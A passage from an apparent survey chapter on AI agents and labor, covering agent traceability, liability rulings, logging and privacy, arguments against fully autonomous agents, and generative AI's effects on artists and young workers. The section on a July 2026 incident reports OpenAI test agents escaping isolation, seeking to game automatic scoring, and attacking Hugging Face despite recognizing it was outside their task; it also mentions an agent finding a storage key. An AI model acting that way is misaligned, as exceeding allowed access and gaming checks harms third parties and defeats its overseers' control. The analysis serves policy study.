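Dana's lawyer would depend on what the companies had recorded or published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), presented at FAccT in June 2026, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications that could use tools, 5 worked mainly through a browser or a computer's screen, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including its developer, its abilities, how users could supervise it, how it identified itself to websites and how the developer had tested it.

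They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were much more common in the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 of which were empty. Some of the findings bear directly on traceability:

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented default practice of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Detailed record of actions available | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
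| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Cryptographic signature on web requests | 1 |
| Safety documentation for the agent itself and not only its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a website can confirm where they came from by checking the signature against a published key. Six agents instead presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Safety disclosure also varied widely between companies. The researchers found information in all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code but in only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

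These figures describe what companies publish, which may be less than what they do. The researchers did not test the agents. A business platform may also give its customers documents that outsiders never see. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. They also excluded specialized products, so an agent built only for benefits claims would not appear. Still, a record that nobody outside the company knows about is of little use to Dana until a court orders the company to hand it over.

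Some of the gaps are deliberate. Amazon threatened to sue Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site. Perplexity has argued that assistants like its own "work just like a human assistant" and shouldn't have to follow the rules websites set for automated visitors. An identifier lets a website hold somebody responsible, but a shop could also use it to block agents that find customers better prices elsewhere.

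### What courts and governments have decided

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) concluded that responsibility for harm caused by AI agents is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". It left open whether the owner, the user who triggered the agent's action or the organization that deployed the agent should answer for the harm, and it identified missing basics such as a reliable way to verify identity. Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents trigger one another's actions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls this the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties made decisions that nobody can trace the harm to one of them.

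Courts, however, can decide who pays without a full explanation of how the software worked. The 2024 Air Canada ruling, which Gabriel and his colleagues cited, is an example. The chatbot had told the customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for the discount after his trip, though another page on the airline's website ruled this out. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, without needing anyone to explain how the chatbot came up with its answer.

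Later rulings were similar. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision by a German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression, despite Google's argument that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), regulators and insurers have also been making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented.

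In both cases, a company used its own software to address the public through its own service. An agent like Dana's passes information between companies and can harm people who never dealt with any of them. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* still called the legal question "wide open". Governments have begun to answer at least part of it. Singapore's January 2026 guidance on agents keeps organizations legally accountable for what their agents do. Brinsa reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat agents as independent actors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senators from both parties then called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

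Medsker and Virmani describe a retreat in Europe. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and a further proposal pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027 or 2028. But Jenkins and colleagues note that the revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software can count as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

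That difference could matter a great deal for agents. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. If every company in Dana's case had been careful, she would recover nothing for negligence. The law could instead make a company pay regardless of fault, or it could keep the riskiest systems off the market, as some researchers propose for fully autonomous agents.

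### Whether traceability means surveillance

A log of Dana's claim would contain her wages and perhaps information about her health or her children. As people do more through agents, records of their agents' activity will reveal more about their lives. Chan and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposals. They noted that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of what agents do passes through a few companies, and that governments or those companies could abuse the access. They added that a loss of anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

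Records that protect people from an AI agent can also expose those people, which Jenkins and colleagues call a paradox. A medical agent that could make a fatal mistake needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain a patient's intimate secrets, and someone may later use it for another purpose. AI ethics scholars have particular reason to take this risk seriously, since agencies have used the data they hold on poor families to build risk scores like those in Allegheny County and the Netherlands.

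Advocates of traceability reply that there are options between recording everything and recording nothing. They suggest collecting more only where the stakes are higher, so that an agent trading stocks would leave a fuller record than one planning a birthday party. Real-time monitoring can work without stored logs. A trusted intermediary could hold a user's identity and release it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. Regulators could often use statistics instead of individual records. Jenkins and colleagues sensibly propose judging such designs by whether developers, regulators, users and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

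In Dana's case, the conflict is fairly small because much of the useful evidence concerns the companies: how the connector dated wages, which version of the assistant was running, and whether it was set to ask for confirmation. Investigators could learn most of this without reading about her children. They would find it harder to avoid private information in a dispute over an agent's advice about depression, because the conversation itself would be the evidence.

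These safeguards work best when the institution that holds the records follows its own rules. They are weaker against a government that changes the rules after collecting the data, so it is often safest not to keep a record at all. This is a good argument for short retention periods but a weaker one against keeping any logs, because companies are likely to keep some records for their own purposes. Without a right to see those records, Dana would be the only party without access to them.

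Requiring agents to be traceable also affects who can offer them. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies, however much data they collected. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source identifiers that anyone could attach to an agent. They cite Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model. They would also consider limiting the requirement to dangerous uses, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens. They warn, though, that people harmed by agents may lack the power to act on what the records show. To contest a fraud accusation, Dana would need the logs, someone who could interpret them, and an appeal the state had to hear.

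## The case against fully autonomous agents

Logs and liability mostly help after an agent has hurt somebody. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued that companies should not build the riskiest agents at all. Mitchell had helped write the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and all four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

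In 2023 Mitchell had criticized people who worried about a future catastrophe and ignored present harms. The 2025 paper covers present harms such as job loss, but it gives most weight to people losing control of software, which had mainly worried safety researchers. It cites the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. But Mitchell's argument doesn't require AI to be brilliant, because an agent that makes mistakes is also dangerous if it has enough control.

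### Five levels of agent

The paper ranks agents by how much of a program's behavior the model decides. Here is how each level might look in software that answers a shop's email:

| Level | What the model controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It drafts a reply for an employee to read |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It sends an email to refunds or to complaints |
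| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | It picks a search tool and fills in the order number |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | It finds the order, checks the stock, issues a refund and decides that it has finished |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | It writes a program that changes the order database, and runs it |

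Mitchell and her co-authors prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

### Fourteen values

To compare the levels, they collected descriptions of agents from marketing, business surveys, case studies and news stories. They identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage and considered what happens to each as people give up more control.

They concluded that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For example, an agent that can use a bank account to shop can also empty the account. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they thought more autonomy could bring both benefits and risks. An agent that does more of a job can save its user time, but the user may have to spend that time finding its mistakes.

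This argument rests on reasoning about risk, since nobody counted accidents at each level of autonomy. It is most convincing for accuracy, because errors accumulate. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. An agent that checks its own work can do better. The argument is weakest for humanlikeness, because the paper marks that risk as rising with autonomy but explains only that it exists at every level.

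### Whether the argument supports a ban

Even if risk rises steadily with autonomy, that doesn't show where to draw a line. The paper draws it at the fifth level because agents there write their own code, which is a good reason to treat that level separately. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A fifth-level agent could create security breaches that developers didn't foresee.

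The paper defines its fifth level, the fully autonomous agent, in two ways. The table of levels describes an agent that creates and runs new code, while the text describes one that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". A ban based on the table would cover ordinary coding agents, which many programmers now use every day. Using the text's definition would limit the ban to agents that nothing confines, which is easier to defend but close to a demand for constraints that work.

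Mitchell and colleagues also write that they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. But by their own analysis, agents become more helpful at each higher level of autonomy, and greater autonomy might help agents find new solutions to environmental problems. They could reply that semi-autonomous agents offer most of these benefits at less risk. That was plausible in early 2025, but coding agents have since shown that much of a model's usefulness comes from letting it write and run code.

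Their main historical example comes from 1980, when American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared different warning systems. The example supports keeping a person in charge wherever a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, but it has little bearing on low-stakes tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet. The person in charge also has to notice the mistake, and Mittal and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt that they will.

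Most of these premises support imposing stricter conditions on agents as their autonomy and the stakes increase. Justifying a ban also requires showing that nobody can check whether an agent meets those conditions. The paper comes close to making this argument in its conclusion, which calls for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits and cannot override them. Until such methods exist, a company's assurance that it has confined an agent is weak evidence, and a ban would be reasonable at least where an escape could do great harm.

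### Agents that can read everything

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, objects to what agents can see. *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) reports that she thinks agents endanger secure messaging and that neither consumers nor businesses are prepared for the risks.

Signal encrypts each message so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read it. But a phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an agent with access to the phone can then read it too, without breaking the encryption. If the agent does its processing on a company's servers, the message may end up there as well.

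In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Whittaker used the example of Christmas shopping, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted people could leave entirely to Microsoft's Copilot. *Мередіт Віттакер* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports her saying that if Copilot followed a family group chat to learn who wanted what, it would need her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the ability to write to her siblings in her name. She called such access a backdoor, meaning a way around a system's security, as *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

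Her siblings would not have agreed to any of this. The agent is also a security risk, since an outsider who hijacked it could access everything it can.

A ban on full autonomy would not solve this problem. A shopping agent that asked for approval before every purchase would be only semi-autonomous, but it would already have read the family's chat. Meeting Whittaker's objection would require limits on the agent's access instead. The family could give the agent a list of presents, for example, though they would then be doing part of the job themselves.

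*Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) describes a November update to Signal's iPhone and Android apps that tries to keep agents out of private chats. Klosowski, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes Signal's decision to turn the setting on by default, which protects people who would never look for it. A group chat is still only as private as the least protected phone in it.

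### Matching oversight to the agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that autonomy is only one of four properties that regulators should look at. They rate each from 0 to 5 and suggest different kinds of oversight for agents with high ratings:

| Property | What it measures | What a high rating calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the agent acts without outside direction | Continuous monitoring and a way to override it |
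| Efficacy | How much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people | Thorough safety measures and impact assessments |
| Goal complexity | How well it can divide a goal into parts and balance them | Better ways of checking work that people struggle to judge |
| Generality | How many kinds of task it can do | Rules that cover more than one industry |

They gave both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, a 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo got only 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect nothing outside the game, while Claude got 3. A Waymo self-driving car scored 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives.

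The two papers disagree less than the first one's title suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy as a goal, because people would lose control. They would make an exception only for a system with wholly contained effects, robust alignment and very limited capabilities. Two groups that advise the European Commission have also favored graded oversight. In a November statement, described in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

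Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how the two schemes differ in practice. Neither paper rates it, but a plausible rating depends heavily on how a programmer sets it up:

| Scheme | Asks before each command, on a test copy | Runs unattended, with keys to live servers |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, table of levels | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Mitchell and colleagues, definition in the text | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous if nothing confines it |
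| Autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 |

The four ratings are more informative here, because the table of levels does not distinguish a harmless setup from a dangerous one. But an agent can move between the columns without anyone deciding it should, as the PocketOS agent did when it found the storage key. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly, but that would not catch a change in the middle of a task.

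The efficacy rating is uncertain because of another gap. The scale covers simulated environments, environments where the agent affects the world only through people, and physical environments. An agent that runs commands on another company's servers fits none of these because it needs no human go-between but doesn't move physical objects.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack was a case of this kind. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded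 that they mainly seemed to want to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze the huge volume of records. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and that OpenAI admitted its part on July 21. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded publicly by asking OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense and to release the details of the hack for others to study. Neither request would limit how autonomous agents can be.

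Several critics objected to calling the agents autonomous. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and said that talk of autonomy or intent let it escape responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warned that investigators who focus on the models' behavior instead of management's decisions could end up building OpenAI's defense for it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a late-July column answering similar objections on Bluesky, had argued that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. That is the better reading, since poor engineering explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked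 another company once they could.

The break-in supports much of what Mitchell and colleagues feared. They had warned that steps that look safe individually could combine to cause harm, and that agents might get past limits set by people. They were also right to object to developing such agents and not only to selling them, because rules covering only products on the market would have missed an internal test.

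The incident gives less support to a ban as the remedy. OpenAI thought it had confined the agents, so it could have believed it was obeying a ban on full autonomy until they escaped. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards it uses for released products would have detected the attack. If so, stricter conditions on testing might have been enough, but METR did not check the claims in that report.

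One incident also cannot show that risk rises at every level of autonomy, because nobody compared these agents with less autonomous ones doing the same tasks. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have done alone, whereas both rating schemes assess agents one at a time.

The philosopher Robert Trumbull drew a different lesson from the attack. In *An ethicist's take* (2026), he argues that companies and policymakers should decide in advance what an agent may not treat as a tool, whatever its goal. Such a rule could put other companies' computers off limits to every agent, however autonomous. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks, so the rule would need barriers that work even when an agent ignores it.

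## Generative AI and the work of artists and knowledge workers

Employers can replace workers with AI systems that are neither autonomous nor good at the job. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, laid off its helpline staff shortly after they voted to unionize and replaced them with a chatbot. It then had to suspend the chatbot, which had advised people to try losing weight. Nguyen and Mateescu (2024) describe the case in *Generative AI and Labor*, a primer for Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They argue that the effect on workers depends on how an industry is organized and who holds power in it, as well as on what AI can do. A mediocre system can still appeal to a manager if it is cheap, few people will complain when it fails, and the staff cannot resist.

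Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype* notes that the organization's researchers had earlier worked on bias audits, one of the field's older subjects. They studied a New York City law that requires annual audits of employers' decision-making software. That work won a best-paper award at FAccT in 2024, and they have since shifted their focus to how AI affects workers.

### Four kinds of harm

The phrase "AI is taking jobs" covers several harms, which differ in how well the AI has to work for them to occur. *Labor, Power, and Belonging* (Almeda, Netzorg and colleagues, 2025) reports the voice actor's case below, and Nguyen and Mateescu report the other cases.

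| Harm | Reported case | How good the AI must be |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A voice actor had recorded audio descriptions of films and television for 20 years. Her client sold its contracts to a company that used synthetic speech | Good enough for the buyer, who may not be the person listening |
| Lower pay | Copywriters "re-humanize" clumsy AI text for less than they used to earn for similar work | Bad enough to need them |
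| Worse work | Software monitors call center workers and guides what they say and how they respond emotionally | Good enough to direct people, even if it can't do their job |
| Unpaid use of past work | The parent company of the publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its authors' publications, and some authors say nobody asked them | It makes no difference, because the company takes the work before the model exists |

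The voice actor lost her client in 2020, when synthetic speech was much worse than it is now, so her case supports the claim about mediocre systems. Employment statistics can directly measure only replacement. The copywriter still counts as employed, and an author may not know that their book helped train a model.

### What artists and voice actors report

Gebru and Hanna, who doubt much of what companies say about AI, wrote *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023) with Harry Jiang and others. The paper, presented at AIES, draws on philosophy and reported cases. According to Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, the paper warned that image generators could replace artists on a project, imitate them without consent, or plagiarize their work, and that artists might stop sharing their work openly. Among other remedies, the paper proposed requiring companies to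 get artists' consent before training on their work and funding research independently of industry.

Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 artists in 2023. Of these, 62 percent agreed that AI models threatened art workers, 45 percent called the models a positive development, and about 22 percent agreed with both statements. Four in five wanted developers to disclose in detail which art they had used for training. About half said they didn't need compensation but cared about who profited from their work.

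A later survey, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), had much bleaker results. It covered 378 professionals, most of whom had sent in a portfolio or other evidence of their work. Ninety percent said generative AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, 75 percent said it had made their job or client base less secure, and 54 percent said it had lowered their income. Almost all respondents disliked the technology. The 2023 survey accepted anyone over 18 who identified as an artist, so the difference in results doesn't show that artists turned against AI between the two surveys. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a survey about workplace effects attracts people with strong complaints.

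About a third of the artists said that superiors or clients encouraged them to use AI, about a third said they were discouraged, and the rest reported neither. Companies with formal employees tended to push AI for efficiency, while freelancers' clients often forbade it because they worried about copyright, quality or their reputation. Since the same tools were available to all of them, this difference is roughly what a theory based on employers' choices would predict.

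In a study presented at FAccT, Almeda and colleagues interviewed 15 voice actors in Canada and the United States between April and September 2024. In hour-long sessions, the researchers demonstrated voice cloning and then described six situations, such as a company offering to buy recordings for a training dataset. The actors answered each with a color, from red for refusal under all circumstances to green for enthusiastic consent.

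Ten of the 15 actors thought some AI tools could help them, for example by removing mouth clicks from an audition recording. One was happy to license a synthetic voice to read the whole *New York Times* aloud each day, since no person could do that in time. But across all six situations, the researchers counted only 12 answers as a yes, and 10 of those came from the five actors with little or no union involvement. The researchers suggest that unions help actors work out and defend their limits. Another explanation is inexperience, because four of those five had worked in the business for two years or less and may have needed the work.

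Six of the actors thought AI was partly to blame for a decline in work. One had gone five months without an audition after getting at least one a week. But Canadian advertising agencies had also locked out union performers for more than 890 days. Another actor, who used to book five or six commercials a year, now booked one at most and blamed the lockout. Interviews can't separate these causes. One organizer pointed out that a client who uses a synthetic voice may never advertise the job, so actors don't know which jobs they have lost.

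### Consent, credit and compensation

Many creative workers ask for consent, credit and compensation when their work is used in training. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) examined these demands through interviews with 20 artists, writers and programmers. The National Association of Voice Actors asks for control instead of credit, which suits a trade that licenses recordings for a limited time and purpose. An actor who voices a McDonald's commercial for a year can't work for Burger King during that year, but can renegotiate or withdraw when it ends. The use of a cloned voice has no end date unless the contract sets one.

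*PRAC3* (2025), also based on interviews with voice actors, added privacy, reputation, and accountability to the earlier demands for consent, credit, and compensation. An actor's reputation can suffer when a clone of their voice performs badly, and payment for the original recording doesn't address that harm.

Consent does little to protect people who can't afford to refuse. One of Almeda's participants would be angry if a client changed a performance with AI, but would probably agree out of gratitude for having been hired. A newcomer had seen a company offer a single $300 payment for ten hours of recordings, and assumed that anybody who asked for more would lose the job to someone who didn't. The best argument for bargaining collectively is that one person's refusal makes little difference to a company that can buy similar recordings from many other people.

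### From the Hollywood strikes to contract terms

Hollywood's writers struck from May to September 2023 and its actors from July to November. According to Nguyen and Mateescu, the writers wanted control over how generative AI was used, with full credit and pay, rather than a ban. Under the contract they won, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they are given was AI-generated. The writers also won minimum staffing for television writing rooms, which protects jobs whether or not AI is the reason for cutting them.

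The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts by Writers Guild members. The guild kept the right to argue that studios may not, but it did not win a prohibition.

The actors wanted studios to get their informed consent before making or using digital replicas of them, to tell them the intended use, and to pay them for it. *AI, Latinidad, and the Union*, a study of audiobook narrators, treats consent and compensation as the workers' two key gains. Critics thought the actors' deal had loopholes studios could exploit.

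Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, again partly over AI, and approved a new contract a year later. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and it lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Otherwise, a studio with a replica could keep producing a striking actor's lines. Nguyen and Mateescu mention that AI versions of actors' voices had already been used to get around the 2023 strike.

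Unions have also negotiated terms on which companies may license members' voices. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) records disagreement about whether such deals help. Studios present them as a new source of income, while unions present the agreed terms and pay as protection. Some actors fear that even a clone they consent to will lower the value of their labor and reduce future work. Both sides could be right, since a famous actor may earn more from a licensed clone while the people who used to get smaller parts earn less. *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype*, by Ananny and Karr, studies how unions use bargaining to shape the use of generative AI in newsrooms.

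Few artists can bargain in this way. An illustrator with thirty clients, for example, has no single employer to strike against. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 38 percent of respondents worked in an industry with organized labor, but only 12 percent belonged to a union or similar body.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up each job's tasks. They compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

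They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the sample as a whole and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This fits the expectation, shared by Narayanan and Kapoor, that society will absorb AI slowly.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. This shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they lost more of them, and base pay did not adjust in the same way.

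Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young workers' employment declined in occupations where people mainly had the model do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mainly used it to support their own work. They don't present this as proof that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

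Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the finding against public data from 21 states, comparing employment in the year before ChatGPT with employment at the end of 2025. In the most exposed industries, employment fell relative to employment elsewhere by about 20 percent among workers aged 22 to 24 and about 5 percent among those aged 35 to 44. Employment among the younger workers was therefore about 16 percent lower than the general weakness of exposed industries would explain (0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84). In a separate household survey, the gap was 12 percent, but it shrank to about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, when Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

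Meng and Chen then applied the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermath, and found gaps of about 15 and 18 percent, which language models could not have caused. In a downturn, employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people who are just starting out. One difference is that exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier periods but apparently did not this time. Meng and Chen conclude that young people's access to these jobs has probably weakened, but that the data can't show why.

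Studies of companies using AI are divided. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI, and another that linked adoption of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The best-known contrary finding comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release and could rule out any larger than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes how they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to employment records. Employers had reorganized tasks, adding work such as checking AI output, without changing how much people worked or earned.

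The Danish results are stronger evidence about cause because the researchers knew who used chatbots. But the results only run to around the end of 2024, before companies had capable agents, and most of the American gap could have appeared without a visible effect on average earnings.

Labor-centered scholars had expected beginners to suffer first. Nguyen and Mateescu cited a January 2024 survey for the Animation Guild, in which most layoffs affected entry-level and junior roles. They also noted that women and people of color held more than 80 percent of Hollywood's entry-level positions but only a third of executive producer jobs. A hiring freeze can therefore undo an industry's progress on diversity even if nobody makes a discriminatory decision.

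Their wider claim about workers' power is harder to confirm. If it is right, the same AI should displace fewer people where workers are better organized. Meng and Chen compared states by union membership and by laws that weaken unions, but the results did not identify how employers were responding. Workers' power can also hurt newcomers, because a union or seniority rule that protects existing staff may leave an employer able to cut only its hiring budget.

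### Images, freelance work and call centers

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes Stanford research on an online image marketplace, where the arrival of AI images raised total sales but displaced human creators. Nguyen and Mateescu rely on reporting from Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines, where freelancers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr described falling rates and fewer commissions. These accounts don't measure how much of the decline AI caused. Data on American artistic occupations show no general collapse in earnings in the first years after ChatGPT, although staffing and contracts may change before pay does.

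Call centers are a better test because their work is easy to define and companies have tried hard to automate it. Nguyen and Mateescu report that some software used to coach call center workers also collects their conversations to train chatbots that may replace them, and that the workers often receive nothing in return.

Yet in May, Fortune (2026) described AI as helping offshore call centers grow. According to Outsource Accelerator's summary of the story, *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, Philippine call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. Economists compared this with the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient engines led people to burn more coal because they found more uses for it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia,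 told Fortune that AI also makes language easier to trade across borders, which helps companies hire abroad.

Most of the years from 2016 to 2025 came before modern chatbots, so the doubling is weak evidence about their effect. The American job cuts aren't clear evidence either, because a company that cuts support jobs at home may be replacing people with AI, moving the work abroad or simply saving money.

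### How AI can be overhyped and still take jobs

Critics of these scholars see a contradiction between suggesting that AI is poor and saying that it takes jobs, since employers should have no use for AI that can't do the work. Nguyen and Mateescu are open to this objection. They wrote in 2024 that generative AI "merely responds to prompts by summarizing content" and that earlier predictions of mass unemployment from AI had not come true, but they also warned of layoffs, lower pay and displacement.

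Nguyen and Mateescu argue that employers act on what they believe about AI, so someone can lose a job because of an exaggerated claim before anyone has tested it. Employers can also use AI as an excuse for job cuts, they add. The Arena Group, which owned *Sports Illustrated*, announced AI-written articles and job cuts at the same time, after years of financial decline. Nguyen and Mateescu suspect that such decisions often depend less on how well AI replaces people than on which work a company no longer values.

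These replies conflict to some extent. If AI is only an excuse for cutting jobs, restraining it would not have saved them. If employers are mistaken about AI, many should notice and reverse their decisions. The eating disorder charity suspended its chatbot, and McDonald's dropped a drive-through trial of AI order-taking after it performed badly. But the gap in young workers' employment has kept widening, even though disappointed employers have had more than three years to start hiring again. If AI is a substantial cause of that gap, it probably does much of their work well enough.

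The scholars' position is strongest where the people who receive bad work can't go elsewhere. Nguyen and Mateescu report that AI translation in the American immigration system has undermined asylum cases. Asylum seekers can't choose a different immigration system, so the agency may save money on interpreters for years without losing applicants. Similarly, blind viewers have little say over who narrates a film.

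Scholars who worry about workers may also think the technology works well. Almeda and colleagues worry about voice actors partly because they consider the imitation of almost any voice "essentially solved" for the world's most common languages.

### An agenda for tools that support workers

In October 2026 Narayanan and Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, proposed changing the technology itself. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026), they object to the assumption that AI naturally develops toward doing by itself everything a person can do. They accept that automation is sometimes good and that people sometimes oppose it out of narrow self-interest. But they think financial incentives and the culture of computer science have drawn too much research toward automation and too little toward tools that people work with.

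One of their proposals is the "white box" agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works. Suppose a lawyer asks for a memo on whether a client can break a lease. A typical agent returns only the finished memo. A white-box agent would also show which cases it found, why it set some aside and which conclusions were uncertain, so that the lawyer could correct it before it finished the memo.

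To build such agents, developers need process traces, which are records of the steps people take to make a finished product. Programmers have published huge numbers of these, because shared code repositories preserve each revision, but law and medicine have nothing similar. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs that nobody could read. They think those agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more capable.

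They also want agents to reply quickly enough for people to discuss the work with them. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, people would stop discussing the work with him and just hand it over.

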